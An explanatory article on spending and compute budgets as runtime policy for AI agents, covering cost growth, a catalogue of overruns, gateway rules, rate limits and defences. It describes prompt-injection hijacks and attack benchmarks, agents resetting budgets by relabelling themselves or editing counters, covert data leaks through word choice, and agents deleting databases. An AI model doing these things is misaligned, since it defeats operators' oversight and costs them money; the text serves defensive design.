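# Compute and spending budgets as policy conditions for AI agents

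## What AI agents consume and how their costs run away

An AI agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses and carries out actions through tools, such as running a command or searching the web. The company that hosts the model charges for the text it processes, and the tools use processor time or disk space, or carry their own fees. Software outside the agent can track this use as it happens and allow or block the agent's next action based on the total. An operator might let a session call the model until its calls have cost $5, then refuse any more. Such a budget is a policy condition, like a file permission, but whether it allows an action can change as the agent works.

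Operators want compute and spending budgets mainly because agents can run for days with nobody watching each step, and operators are billed later. The size of the bill depends on the agent's central loop.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Most agents follow the same pattern. The program assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, for example to list the files in a folder. The program runs any requested call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop normally stops when the model writes a message to the user instead of requesting another tool, and it can include hundreds of tool calls before then. A round is one model call and the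 tool call that follows it.

Providers measure text in tokens, which are short fragments of words, and charge different prices for different kinds. Input tokens cover everything in the prompt. Anthropic includes tool descriptions in this count, so a long tool list costs money in every round even if the agent never uses most of the tools. Output tokens cover what the model writes, and each costs more than an input token because the model generates them one at a time. Reasoning tokens cover the model's working before it answers. Providers bill for them even though the user may never see them, and *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) puts their volume at 5 to 50 times that of the visible output.

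Tools add charges that token counts don't include, and money is the only unit in which all these charges can be added up. Running a command on the operator's own machine uses processor time. Hosted tools carry fees. In October 2025, Anthropic charged $10 per 1,000 web searches, plus the cost of the tokens that the search results added to the prompt. The price of saving a prompt for reuse can also depend on how long the provider stores it.

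### Why cost outruns the number of rounds

Codex sends the whole history again in every round, because each request to the model has to stand on its own. Suppose each round adds k tokens to the history. The first round sends k tokens, the second sends 2k, and the n-th sends nk, so n rounds bill

k + 2k + … + nk = k·n(n+1)/2

input tokens. With 1,000 new tokens a round, 100 rounds bill 5.05 million tokens, although the history at the end is only 100,000 tokens long. Two hundred rounds bill 20.1 million, about four times as much for twice the work. An agent stuck in a loop therefore gets more expensive per round the longer it stays stuck.

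Providers soften this with caching. If a new prompt begins with exactly the text of an earlier one, the provider reuses its earlier computation and charges less for the repeated part. Anthropic bills repeated input at between 0.025 and 0.1 times the normal price, depending on the model. Writing c for that fraction, and ignoring any surcharge for saving text to the cache, the bill comes to the equivalent of

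k·n + c·k·n(n−1)/2

full-price tokens. For Claude Opus 5.5, where c is 0.05 and the listed prices imply $4 per million input tokens, the 100 rounds above cost about $1.39 in place of $20.20. Bolin writes that cache hits make the cost of sampling the model linear. That may hold for the computation, but a bill that puts any price at all on cached tokens still has a quadratic term. At c = 0.05 the cached history becomes the larger part of the input bill after 41 rounds.

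Measurements agree with the formula. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times each on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems with tests. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the one model whose costs they broke down, cached input cost the most in total in every phase, even though it had the lowest price per token. They call the growth of input exponential, but resending the history makes it grow quadratically, which is slower.

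The discount is also easy to lose. Changing the tool list or the model in the middle of a conversation breaks the match with the earlier prompt, as did an early bug in Codex that listed some tools in an inconsistent order. At c = 0.05, a miss makes the history cost twenty times as much in that round, even though the agent is doing nothing different.

Long runs eventually fill the context window, the maximum number of tokens a model can handle in one call. Codex replaces the history with a shorter summary once the history passes a threshold, a step called compaction. If the threshold is L tokens, no round sends much more than L, and the bill for n rounds is roughly n·L tokens at most. Compaction therefore keeps growth linear over a long run, but it does not limit the number of rounds.

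The task does not fix n in advance either. Bai and colleagues found that runs on the same task differed by up to 30 times in total tokens, though on average the most expensive of four runs cost about twice as much as the cheapest. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) reports a spread of only 1.34 times when an agent repeats an identical task description. A typical run is therefore fairly predictable, but rare runs can make forecasts badly wrong. In the study by Bai and colleagues, accuracy peaked at intermediate cost, and the most expensive runs kept viewing and editing the same files. On the 100 problems that every model failed, Kimi-K2 used about 2 million more tokens than on the 230 that every model solved, while GPT-5 used less than half a million more. They suggest the likely reason is that models cannot reliably detect when a task is hopeless and stop. The eight models date from 2025,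 so the absolute figures are probably out of date.

### The recorded overruns

The best evidence from outside benchmarks is Khan's catalogue of 63 confirmed overruns in 21 agent frameworks, the software libraries developers use to build agents. The cases date from 2023 to April 2026 and come from GitHub, where open-source projects keep their code and a public list of reported problems, called issues.

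Khan started from agent projects with at least 1,000 stars, a rough sign of popularity, and kept those that offered a cost or token limit or had an issue whose title mentioned runaway spending. Searching their issues for terms such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway" gave 167 candidates. Khan kept issues that reported a dollar loss or a multiplied token count, described a specific way the failure happened, or showed that a maintainer had acknowledged the problem. That left 110 entries: the 63 incidents, 28 cases in which maintainers admitted that a working limit was missing, 14 requests for such a limit, and 5 borderline cases.

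Khan sorts all 110 entries, not only the incidents, into eight mechanisms.

| Mechanism | Entries | Frameworks | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry loop | 27 | 12 | The agent repeats a failing step and pays each time |
| Cost observability | 22 | 9 | The operator gets wrong or missing cost figures |
| Context amplification | 13 | 7 | The prompt keeps growing |
| Storage amplification | 13 | 5 | Stored data multiplies the cost |
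| Missing budget primitive | 12 | 6 | The framework has no working spending limit |
| Delegation fan-out | 11 | 6 | Several sub-agents draw on one budget at once |
| Dropped provider options | 6 | 3 | The framework ignores a setting, such as a retry limit |
| Multimodal amplification | 6 | 2 | An image or other media file inflates the prompt |

In one entry, a component of the Mastra framework that observes the agent sent up to 2 million tokens in a single call. In another, LangChain inserted an image into the prompt as text, which overflowed the model's context window 31 times over. A user of Anthropic's Claude Code spent $235 in four days because compaction, the step meant to keep prompts short, began to loop. The sums are still modest, and the largest loss in the catalogue is about $2,150, from one user.

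How far to trust the sorting depends on which labels are in question. A second person, who had not seen Khan's codes, labelled the entries again, and Khan compared the two sets with Cohen's kappa. This statistic takes the observed agreement p_o and corrects it for the agreement p_e that chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. On a four-way label (fixed bug, unfixed bug, maintainer's statement, feature request), the raters agreed 89.4% of the time, for a high kappa of 0.837. On the eight mechanisms, kappa was only 0.44. The raters agreed fairly well on two of the mechanisms, cost observability (0.78) and multimodal amplification (0.65), but the others overlap. For example, an agent that retries forever because the framework ignored its retry limit belongs in two rows of the table. Khan therefore calls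 the eight-way split exploratory, and the exact counts are not reliable.

The 63/28/14/5 split is an editorial grouping, separate from the four-way label that the raters scored, and Khan concedes that no single column of the published data reproduces it. The kappa of 0.837 is therefore not evidence for the headline figure of 63. The catalogue does show that overruns recur across many independently built projects.

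Khan's catalogue cannot show how common these incidents are, because Khan chose projects partly for their signs of budget trouble and then searched them for more. The catalogue also leaves out closed products such as Cursor and any incident that a company kept to itself. Most importantly, nobody knows how many agent runs took place without trouble. Khan also checked a second group of 20 projects, picked by popularity without any budget keywords, and found candidate cases in 12 of them. A single person coded this group, and the 60% is the share of projects with at least one candidate report, so a project counts even if only one run in a million went wrong.

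The same caution applies to Khan's observation that no overrun in the catalogue was caught before a user had paid for it. Users have little reason to file an issue about an overrun that a limit stopped in time, so a collection of issues would leave out most of these cases however well limits worked.

### Larger stories, and the caps companies now set

Much bigger figures circulate. The best known is a $47,000 bill, more than twenty times the largest loss in the catalogue, from four agents that ran for eleven days before anyone looked at the invoice. In Okodi's version, *The AI Agent That Cost $47,000 While Everyone Thought It Was Working*, two of the agents had been sending each other requests for clarification around the clock. Anhaia, in *The Agent That Spent $47K on Itself*, traces the story to a Medium post that the site Tech Startups picked up in November 2025. freeCodeCamp's *How to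 build a production safe agent loop* repeats it alongside a Claude Code loop that supposedly cost between $16,000 and $50,000 in five hours, a range so wide that it suggests a guess. The mechanism is plausible and matches Khan's cases, but the amounts are hearsay until an invoice or a named company turns up.

Companies have begun to limit AI spending. Digiday's *The case for and against AI token capping* reports that PMG, an American media agency, limits each employee to $50 a day and gives staff who hit the limit more than once either a larger budget or advice on using different models. Gurman's *Apple lowers internal AI usage budgets in move to reduce spending* reports, citing unnamed sources, that Apple cut the daily cap for some engineers from $300 to $200 in October 2026; Apple declined to comment. These caps apply to people, who can ask for more. A cap's wording also matters. Gurman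 gives Uber's limit as $1,500 a month for each AI coding tool, while ITPro's *Apple set to cap employee AI use amid rising costs* gives it as $1,500 a month in tokens for staff. For an engineer with two tools, the first reading allows twice as much as the second.

### What a limit needs, and what it is for

A budget is the total amount of a resource that may be used within a stated scope, such as a task, a session, a team or a month. Enforcing one requires a meter that measures use and updates a counter, the stored running total. It also requires something that can refuse further use. In agent systems this is usually a gateway, a trusted component that the agent's model and tool calls pass through and that can block them.

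A gateway controls only the calls that reach it. Security engineers use the term "complete mediation" for the requirement that every relevant action pass through the enforcing component, and agents make this hard to meet. Codex sandboxes its own command-line tool, but Bolin points out that tools a user connects from outside have to enforce their own restrictions. Billing has the same gaps. In IT Brew's *A survival guide for your AI bills*, a consultant describes asking Microsoft's Copilot for last night's sales, which come from Salesforce, and then having it open a ticket in ServiceNow. All three companies charge by consumption, so a counter attached only to Copilot misses the charges from Salesforce and ServiceNow.

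The right limit also depends on its purpose. A limit meant to control the bill counts money over weeks or months, and going over by a few percent does little harm. A limit meant to keep a service available should count requests or tokens per minute, because a flood of cheap requests can overwhelm a shared server without using much of anyone's budget. Slowing the agent down may be enough in that case. A limit meant to restrict what an agent can do must be stricter than either, because a single extra action may do the damage, and a harmful action can cost very little. A $1,500 monthly cap controls the bill, but it still lets an agent spend the whole sum in one night and delete any file it can reach.

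## Cost counters as conditions on an agent's next action

To apply a budget to an agent's next action, the gateway has to keep some record of what the agent has already done.

### The policy function

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, write a policy as a function of four inputs:

π(A, P_i, s*, Σ) → [0, 1]

The output is the probability that the proposed action would break the policy. A hard limit, which an external system enforces regardless of what the agent decides, needs only the values 0 (allow) and 1 (deny).

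A is the agent's identity and what the operator has recorded about it, such as its owner, purpose and tools. A budget rule can use A to look up the agent's spending limit, say $5 for a research agent and $50 for a coding agent.

The path P_i is the list of the i steps the agent has completed, with the kind, input and output of each. A step can be a model call, a tool call or a delegation to another agent. Any of these can cost money, so a spending rule has to count them all.

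s* is the proposed action, described by its kind and its input. It has no output yet because it hasn't run. This is awkward for budgets: before a model call, the gateway can measure the prompt but not the answer, so it can work out only part of the price.

Σ is shared state, the facts that no single agent's path contains. A team's monthly spending is part of Σ because several agents add to it. When they spend at the same moment, the total that the gateway reads may already be out of date.

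Kaptein and colleagues require the function to be deterministic, so that the same inputs always produce the same output. An auditor can then recompute any decision from the logged inputs. A language model asked to judge an action doesn't meet this requirement, so they record its verdict as another step in the path, where a deterministic policy can read it.

Ordinary access control is a very limited case of the function. It uses only A and the kind of action:

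π = 0 if the action's kind is on A's allowed list, and 1 otherwise

An agent with permission to search the web is therefore allowed its thousandth search just as it was allowed its first. A prompt telling the agent to spend no more than $5 is an advisory budget. It doesn't fit the function, because it changes which actions the agent is likely to propose but doesn't check or stop them.

The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments, and two of its authors are affiliated with Kyvvu, the company whose policy engine it describes. One part of the framework also suits budgets badly. Its only example of a resource limit counts steps, and the score rises in a straight line until it reaches 1 at the maximum. The engine then combines the scores of all policies:

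v = 1 − (1 − π_1)(1 − π_2)…(1 − π_n)

If an operator writes a spending limit in the same way, an agent that has used half its steps and half its money scores 0.5 on each, and its combined score is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. But the agent has broken no limit, and nothing suggests a 75% chance that its next action will. The formula also treats the two scores as independent, although steps and spending rise together. Kaptein and colleagues concede that Kyvvu's engine currently uses the scores as a measure of seriousness and that they have not been checked against real violation rates. Budget rules can avoid the problem by returning only 0 or 1, so that the formula denies an action if any rule denies it.

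### Counters in place of the history

A path can run to thousands of steps, and rereading it before every action would be slow. Kaptein and colleagues instead keep a small state vector for each task, a handful of values that the engine updates after every step. Write z_i for the vector after i steps. The engine needs one rule to update it and another to decide from it:

z_(i+1) = u(z_i, s_(i+1))

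π(A, P_i, s*, Σ) = g(A, z_i, s*, Σ)

If the second equation holds for every possible path, z is a sufficient statistic, meaning it keeps everything in the path that could affect the decision and drops the rest. For the rule "never spend more than $5", z is a single number, the total spent so far. An agent that has spent $3.10 on 300 cheap calls gets the same decision as one that has spent $3.10 on four expensive calls.

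Counters are enough for some rules but not others. The rule "Never repeat a call that has already failed" requires a list of the failed calls, and "Pay only an invoice that the agent has read" requires the contents of the invoices.

### One run under three rules

Take an agent that is writing a report on component prices and may buy data from a commercial site. Its spending covers model calls, tool fees and purchases. The operator sets three rules:

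- Cap: deny a call if the amount already spent plus the most the call can cost is above $5.
- Wind-down: once spending is above $4, allow only tools that save or report work.
- Approval: after three failed payments, hold any further payment until a human approves it.

The state vector has two entries, dollars spent and failed payments, and both start at zero. To keep the table short, the cost of each call includes the model call that follows it, and a refused call costs nothing.

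| Step | Proposed call | Most it can cost | Spent so far | Failed payments | Decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search the web | $0.60 | $0.00 | 0 | Allow | Costs $0.60 |
| 2 | Buy price data | $1.50 | $0.60 | 0 | Allow | Bank declines the card; costs $0.10 |
| 3 | Buy price data | $1.50 | $0.70 | 1 | Allow | Bank declines the card; costs $0.10 |
| 4 | Buy price data | $1.50 | $0.80 | 2 | Allow | Bank declines the card; costs $0.10 |
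| 5 | Buy price data | $1.50 | $0.90 | 3 | Hold (approval) | A human corrects the card details and approves; costs $1.50 |
| 6 | Analyse the data | $1.80 | $2.40 | 3 | Allow | Costs $1.80 |
| 7 | Search the web | $0.60 | $4.20 | 3 | Deny (wind-down) | Nothing runs |
| 8 | Save the draft | $0.20 | $4.20 | 3 | Allow | Costs $0.20 |
| 9 | Send the report with charts | $0.70 | $4.40 | 3 | Deny (cap) | Nothing runs |
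| 10 | Send the report as plain text | $0.30 | $4.40 | 3 | Allow | Costs $0.30 |

The agent finished after spending $4.70. It proposed the same web search at steps 1 and 7, and the gateway allowed the first but refused the second because the spending counter had changed. Access control would have had to allow both searches or refuse both.

Step 6 shows a weakness in the wind-down rule, which checks only what the agent has already spent. If the agent had already spent $3.20, the $1.80 analysis would have passed both spending rules and brought the total to exactly $5.00, leaving nothing for saving the results. To guarantee a dollar for saving, the rule has to count the proposed cost and deny any call, except one that saves the results, that would take spending above $4. The gateway would have refused step 6 under that rule as well. Keeping this reserve means the useful work stops earlier.

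The count of failed payments never goes down, so every later payment in this task also needs approval. If a successful payment reset the count to zero, the agent could fail twice, buy something trivial, and fail twice more without a human hearing about it.

Asking for approval only after repeated failures also keeps the number of requests low. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026), a paper on software for running agents, cites a finding that users approve about 93% of permission prompts in Claude Code. Most of those requests may have been fine, but people who approve almost every request may not be checking carefully.

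In practice a refusal uses some of the budget, because the agent has to read it in another model call and often tries again. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports how often this happened with a policy engine built at Google. On Toolathlon, a set of 108 long office and software tasks, the engine blocked an average of 2.16 actions per task, and the agent recovered from 84% of the blocks within one retry. Agents restricted to a fixed list of tools that lacked one they thought they needed kept retrying until they hit a limit of 200 retries. The cap therefore has to cover model calls too, but the wind-down rule has to allow them, since the agent needs a model call to ask for its work to be saved.

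### What a monitor can enforce by halting

In 2000, Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which policies a monitor can enforce if all it can do is observe a program's steps and stop the program before a forbidden one. His answer was that the policy must be a safety property, which roughly means a rule that some bad thing never happens. Three conditions make this precise:

1. Each run must pass or fail by itself, without comparison to other possible runs.
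2. Once a run has broken the rule, nothing it does later can repair the violation.
3. Every violation must show up after a finite number of steps.

"Never spend more than B" meets all three conditions. Whether a run complies depends only on the spending in that run, and any violation happens at a definite step. A later refund doesn't undo the violation, because the total has already exceeded B.

The monitor must also be able to stop the step that would cause the violation, and for this it needs an upper limit on the cost of that step. Let C_i be the total after i steps and m the most the next action can cost. The gateway allows the action only if C_i + m ≤ B. The real cost c is at most m, so

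C_(i+1) = C_i + c ≤ C_i + m ≤ B

A refused action leaves the total unchanged. The total starts at zero, so by induction it never passes B. Without m the argument fails, because an agent that has spent $4.99 could make a call that turns out to cost $50.

*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) adds a distinction that Schneider's conditions lack, between actions that a monitor can prevent and events that it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. One example policy forbids logging in for three time units after a failure. A monitor can enforce this by blocking the login, even though it can't prevent the failure. Another policy requires the system to deliver within three time units of a request. This is also a safety property, but no monitor can enforce it by halting the system, because the deadline still passes.

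The approval rule works like the login example. The gateway can't stop a bank from declining a card, but it can block the next payment. A charge that builds up over time is more like the missed delivery. Suppose the agent rents a server for $0.50 an hour and the gateway halts the agent at $4.90. The total will still pass $5 twelve minutes later unless the gateway can also shut down the server.

A monitor that can only halt an agent can't enforce "finish the task within B". While the agent has money left, it might still finish, so the monitor can't reject the run for failing to, and halting the agent at the cap leaves the task unfinished. In Schneider's similar example from online shopping, once a customer has paid, a monitor can stop the seller from doing anything except delivering the service, but the seller can still do nothing. The wind-down rule can likewise restrict an agent to saving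 or reporting its work, but can't make it do either.

More powerful monitors help a little. Basin and colleagues mention models by Ligatti and others in which the monitor can insert its own actions. A gateway of that kind could save the draft when the money runs low, but it could finish the report only if it were able to do the agent's job.

A gateway can also stay under a cap by refusing everything, which would be useless. Kaptein and colleagues therefore set the goal as completing as much valuable work as possible while keeping expected violations under a limit. To judge whether a cap is well chosen, an operator has to look at how many tasks agents finish under it.

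Schneider's result means that monitors running side by side enforce all of their policies together, so an operator can build and test the cap, wind-down and approval rules separately.

Schneider also lists assumptions that the method depends on. One is that the monitor's memory is finite, and one of his examples of a rule that would need unlimited memory involves an ever-growing sum. A total capped at B avoids this problem. Counting up to $5 in ten-millionths of a dollar takes 26 bits, and counting up to three failed payments takes two more. Another assumption is that the program can't change the monitor's variables, so a spending counter can't enforce a limit if it is stored in a file that the agent can edit.

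### Permissions that change with use

Traditional access control only decides whether a user may open a file. Park and Sandhu (2004), in *The UCONABC Usage Control Model*, extended it to cover what happens during and after that decision. In their model, using something can change the facts that later decisions depend on, a property they call mutability. For example, a prepaid balance falls with each song played. An agent's spending counter works the same way.

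The model also allows ongoing control, in which the system keeps checking during use and can withdraw permission partway through. This matters when a single action takes a long time. A gateway that checks only before each call cannot stop a model response that runs for ten minutes, but with ongoing control it can count the tokens as they arrive and cut the response off. The policy function can also represent this if the operator treats each chunk of the response as a separate step. Kaptein and colleagues let the system's builder choose the step size and note that larger steps make control less precise.

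Park and Sandhu distinguish three factors in a decision. Authorizations depend on facts about the user and the resource, obligations are things someone must do, and conditions depend on the surroundings, such as the time of day. Under this scheme, the cap and the wind-down rule are authorizations that depend on a changing counter, and the approval rule adds an obligation.

### Counting bytes of a secret

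A budget can count something other than money. In the working version of L3M, each agent has a budget of model calls. Calls are easy to count, but their number is a poor guide to spending, because a call late in a long run can carry a much longer history than an early one and so cost more. In an appendix, Eisenach and colleagues describe a further design, not yet built, for limiting how much secret information an agent can leak.

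Each piece of data carries a label, such as "payroll". For each label K the system keeps two counters. Ingress counts the bytes with that label that have entered the agent's state. Egress counts all the bytes the agent has sent out since it first read any such data. The leak then has an upper bound:

leak(K) ≤ min(ingress[K], egress[K])

The ingress part relies on a theorem called the data-processing inequality. If a secret can affect the output only through the agent's state, the output can't contain more information about the secret than the state does, and the state can't contain more than went into it. The egress part is simpler, because a message can't carry more information than its length allows. The counter has to include every outgoing byte, even in a message that looks harmless, because the agent could hide part of a secret in its choice of words.

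Suppose an agent reads 64 bytes of non-public data and then sends two requests of 50 bytes each. Ingress is 64 bytes and egress is 100, so the agent has leaked at most the smaller of the two, 64 bytes. Taking the minimum for each request separately would give 50 + 50 = 100 bytes, which is more than the agent read. That is still a valid upper bound, but a system that used it would block agents sooner than necessary.

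The bound becomes a policy once an operator sets a limit on it. With a limit of 60 bytes, the gateway would allow the first request, because min(64, 50) = 50, and refuse the second, because min(64, 100) = 64. An agent that had read only 40 bytes could send any number of requests without exceeding the limit.

The byte limit gets around a limitation that Schneider identified. A monitor can't enforce "no secret information leaves" by watching a single run, because whether a message depends on a secret turns on what the program would have sent if the secret had been different. A monitor can check a byte limit, but this cruder rule causes false alarms. The second request, for example, might have been a harmless question about the weather.

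Eisenach and colleagues suggest a way to limit how much an agent can reveal about a secret. An agent with no access to the secret lists N options, and a second agent, which knows the secret, can only pick one of them. The choice reveals at most log₂ N bits, or one byte for 256 options, no matter how much the second agent has read.

The design measures the amount of information that leaves, not its value, so a 32-byte encryption key would fit under the 60-byte limit. The bound also fails if information can leave by a route that the counters don't measure, such as the timing of messages.

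### Harmful actions that cost little

Suppose the agent in the three-rule example proposes a command that costs $0.05 and deletes the company's customer database. The cap allows the command if the agent has spent no more than $4.95 so far. The approval rule doesn't apply because the command isn't a payment. Above $4, the wind-down rule would refuse the command, but only because it doesn't save work. The tools still available above $4 can also do harm, since one that emails a report can also email customer records. Tiffany and colleagues cite real cases in which agents deleted production databases and emptied users' inboxes.

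One response is to count the harm directly, for example emails sent or files deleted. This works when damage builds up in small amounts and the operator can tolerate some of it. A limit of 20 emails keeps a runaway agent from sending 20,000. Counting doesn't help when a single action does all the damage. The only useful limit on deleted customer databases is zero, which is equivalent to an access control rule that forbids deleting them. That limit would also block an agent whose job was to delete an old database.

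Sapien instead makes permission depend on the user's request and on what the agent has found out so far. For each request, a language model writes a policy, and the engine checks each of the agent's tool calls against it. The model that writes the initial policy reads only the request and the tool descriptions, so malicious text on a web page can't reach that model even if it hijacks the agent.

Tiffany and colleagues give the example of the request "refund the person who sent me money last week". A list of allowed tools has to include the one that sends money, so a hijacked agent could send any amount to anyone. A Sapien policy makes the agent list its transactions first. The agent can then send money only to a person, and in an amount, that appears in last week's transactions, so the engine would block a hijacked agent from sending even one cent to anyone else.

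The policies are regular expressions, the patterns programmers use to search text, applied to sequences of tool calls. They can specify order, choice, repetition and interleaved tasks. They can also store the result of one call and check a later call against it. If the request is to carry out a to-do list, the policy contains a placeholder that the engine fills in once the agent has fetched the list. For questions that code can't answer, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document, the policy can use a language model to answer yes or no. The policy is then no longer strictly deterministic, but all the other restrictions still apply if the model wrongly answers yes.

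To test the policies, Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker fully controlled the agent and checked whether the policy allowed any sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of short tasks with 949 attack cases, Sapien policies blocked 93% to 95%, depending on the model, while lists of allowed tools blocked 83% to 87%. On Toolathlon, where the attacks used tools that the task itself needed, Sapien policies blocked 64.6% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and tool lists blocked 32.4%. The researchers wrote the Toolathlon attack goals themselves and judged by hand the cases that their automated checks couldn't settle, so these numbers depend partly on their judgement. Even so, the gap on Toolathlon is large and appears with all four models they tried.

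On Toolathlon, 84% of the attacks that still got through depended on the meaning of some content. For example, one attacker goal was to change a rejection into a strong recommendation to hire in a summary of interview feedback. The agent had to write that summary anyway, so a rule about which file it may write to wouldn't help.

Writing the policy for this extra protection took an average of 148 seconds per task on Toolathlon, compared with 28 seconds for writing a list of tools. An operator also has to budget for the model calls that write the policy. On AgentDojo, agents under Sapien completed one to five fewer of the 97 tasks than agents with no policy.

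Sapien's language can express some budgets. An operator could allow at most three payments by writing three optional payments in a row. A running total also looks possible, because repeated calls accumulate in a list and the checks are ordinary Python code that could add up the amounts. None of the published examples does this. But Sapien checks only tool calls, so an agent that keeps calling the model without using a tool could spend indefinitely. A gateway can run a cost counter alongside the Sapien policy and require both to allow each action. An attack that spends little and uses only what the task permits, such as the altered interview summary, would still get past both.

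## Total caps, rate limits and budget warnings

The $5 cap on the report-writing agent limits how much it can spend, but not how fast. Operators therefore combine total caps with limits on speed and on simultaneous calls, and some also tell the agent how much of its budget is left.

| Control | What it bounds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Total cap | Use over a whole task, day or month | How quickly the agent reaches the cap |
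| Rate limit | Use in a short period | The total, if the agent runs long enough |
| Concurrency limit | The number of calls running at once | The number of calls over time, and the cost of each |
| Advisory budget | Nothing by itself | Everything, if the agent ignores it |

A spending cap that resets is both a total cap and a rate limit. A limit of $200 a day caps total spending within each day, but over a 30-day month it acts as a rate limit and allows $6,000.

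Concurrency limits matter most when the gateway can't determine a call's cost until the call ends. Suppose the gateway admits a call whenever recorded spending is below the cap B, lets at most k calls run at once, and no call can cost more than m. When it admits the last call, recorded spending is below B and at most k calls, including the new one, are running. The final total is therefore below B + k·m. With a $200 cap, ten simultaneous calls and at most $2 a call, the overrun stays under $20. Without a limit on simultaneous calls, the overrun has no such bound.

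### How much a rate limit allows

A common way to build a rate limit is the token bucket, which network engineers use to control data traffic. The tokens in the bucket are permits, not the text tokens that models process. The bucket holds at most b permits and gains r permits per unit of time until it is full. A call that needs S permits goes ahead only if the bucket holds at least S, and the gateway then removes them. *General Characterization Parameters* (Shenker and Wroclawski, 1997), an internet standards document, defines r and b in bytes, but for an agent one permit can stand for one cent.

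The two numbers limit how much an agent can use in any period of length T. Let L(s) be the number of permits in the bucket at the start of the period, A the number added during it, and U the number used. Then

L(s+T) = L(s) + A − U

and so

U = L(s) − L(s+T) + A

The bucket starts with at most b permits, can't end with fewer than zero, and gains at most rT. Therefore

U ≤ b + rT

An agent can reach this bound by emptying a full bucket at once and then using each new permit as it arrives. *Token Bucket Rate Limiting*, a chapter in a networking textbook, draws the bound as a sloping line that a compliant sender's running total never crosses.

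A limit of $50 per ten minutes permits up to $7,200 a day, because a day has 144 ten-minute periods. A token bucket with b = $50 and r = $5 a minute permits up to $7,250 in a day if it starts full.

Adding a $200 daily cap limits the total, while the rate limit controls how quickly the agent can reach it. From a full bucket, the agent needs at least 30 minutes to spend $200, because 50 + 5 × 30 = 200. Without a daily cap, the same formula gives the most an agent can spend before someone reacts to an alarm, which is $350 if the reaction takes an hour and $2,450 if it takes eight hours because everyone is asleep. An operator can also use the formula to choose b and r based on an acceptable loss and a realistic reaction time.

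The bucket must be large enough for the most expensive call the agent will need. Calls get more expensive as the history grows, so an agent could work for hours and then need a call that costs more than b, which would never be allowed. A minimum charge per call guards against floods of cheap requests. Shenker and Wroclawski's scheme for data traffic similarly counts any packet below a minimum size as that size, to allow for each packet's fixed overhead.

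### Fixed and rolling windows

Many products instead limit use within a time window. Cloudflare, an American company that runs network services, added dollar limits to its AI Gateway in June 2026. Its *Control AI costs with spend limits* (2026) gives examples such as $200 a day for each user and $10,000 a day for the whole gateway. An operator can choose a rolling window or a fixed one, which resets at midnight, on Monday or on the first of the month. Cloudflare's *Rate limiting* explains that a fixed limit on requests applies to each ten-minute window separately, while a sliding, or rolling, limit always applies to the last ten minutes.

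With a fixed window, an agent can spend its full allowance just before a reset and again just after it. Under a limit of $50 per ten minutes that resets at 10:00, it could spend $50 at 9:59 and another $50 at 10:00. Spending in any period the length of the window can't exceed twice the limit, because such a period overlaps at most two windows.

A rolling window closes this gap. An agent that spends $50 at 9:59 has to wait until 10:09 before spending more. However, the gateway has to store the amount and time of each recent charge, while a fixed window needs only one total and a reset time. Budget also returns in pieces as old charges drop out, which makes it harder for users to plan. Rolling windows are better at containing a runaway agent, but fixed windows suit monthly accounts because they match the invoice.

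A token bucket guarantees a rolling-window cap only if the operator chooses its capacity b and refill rate r to do so. With b = $50 and r = $5 a minute, an agent can spend $50 immediately and another $50 over the next ten minutes. To hold every ten-minute period to $50, the operator needs b + 10r ≤ 50, for example b = $25 and r = $2.50 a minute, which halves the agent's steady spending rate.

Resets also let a broken agent start spending again. If it hits a daily cap on Friday afternoon and keeps retrying, it can spend the full daily amount on Saturday and again on Sunday. A cap on the whole task would still limit its total spending over the weekend, provided the gateway keeps its count when it restarts.

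### Who shares a counter

According to Cloudflare's *Spend limits*, the gateway checks every applicable rule before each request and blocks the request if any rule is already over budget. It records the cost only after the request finishes, so a burst of simultaneous requests can briefly exceed the limit. The gateway estimates costs from token counts and listed prices, and the limits work only for models whose prices it has.

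Operators can give each user, team or agent a separate budget by attaching a label, such as agent_id, to its requests. The gateway opens a new budget for each new value. When it announced the feature, Cloudflare (2026) acknowledged that the gateway doesn't verify these labels. An agent that can write its own agent_id could therefore get a new budget by changing it. Cloudflare can instead add a verified user ID for people who log in through its access service, but requests that use a service token, the usual login for software, don't carry that ID. The announcement described verified identities for agents as a closed beta. Until an operator can verify agents' identities, a shared cap over all agents is a useful backstop, because an agent can't reset it by changing its label.

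The last part of Microsoft's series *The Economics of Agent Optimization* describes similar limits for the company's Foundry platform. Each gateway keeps its own counters, so an agent that can reach two gateways may get two allowances. The limits also count text tokens, while finance departments plan in dollars, and Microsoft points out that a token quota doesn't convert to a fixed dollar amount because prices differ between models.

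The platforms also return different error codes when a caller reaches a limit. Foundry returns 429 when a caller sends requests too quickly and 403 when it has used up its quota, so a program can use the code to determine whether waiting a minute will help. Cloudflare returns 429 for an exhausted budget, so a program that treats this as a temporary rate limit could keep retrying until midnight.

### Responses near the limit

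In *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs*, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, recommends nested limits on each cycle of the agent's loop, each task and each day. The cycle limit catches a single runaway loop, the task limit catches too much work on one request, and the daily limit catches sustained heavy use. AWS places the checks in a gateway outside the agent so that a malicious prompt can't make the agent bypass them. It also recommends several responses to try before stopping the agent completely. It gives no measurements of how well this works.

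A warning doesn't interrupt the agent's work, but it depends on someone acting in time. If an agent spends $5 a minute, a warning at 80% of a $200 budget leaves eight minutes before the budget runs out. Microsoft compares a budget alert to a smoke detector and argues that an agent also needs a circuit breaker, because alerts based on billing data arrive after the money is spent.

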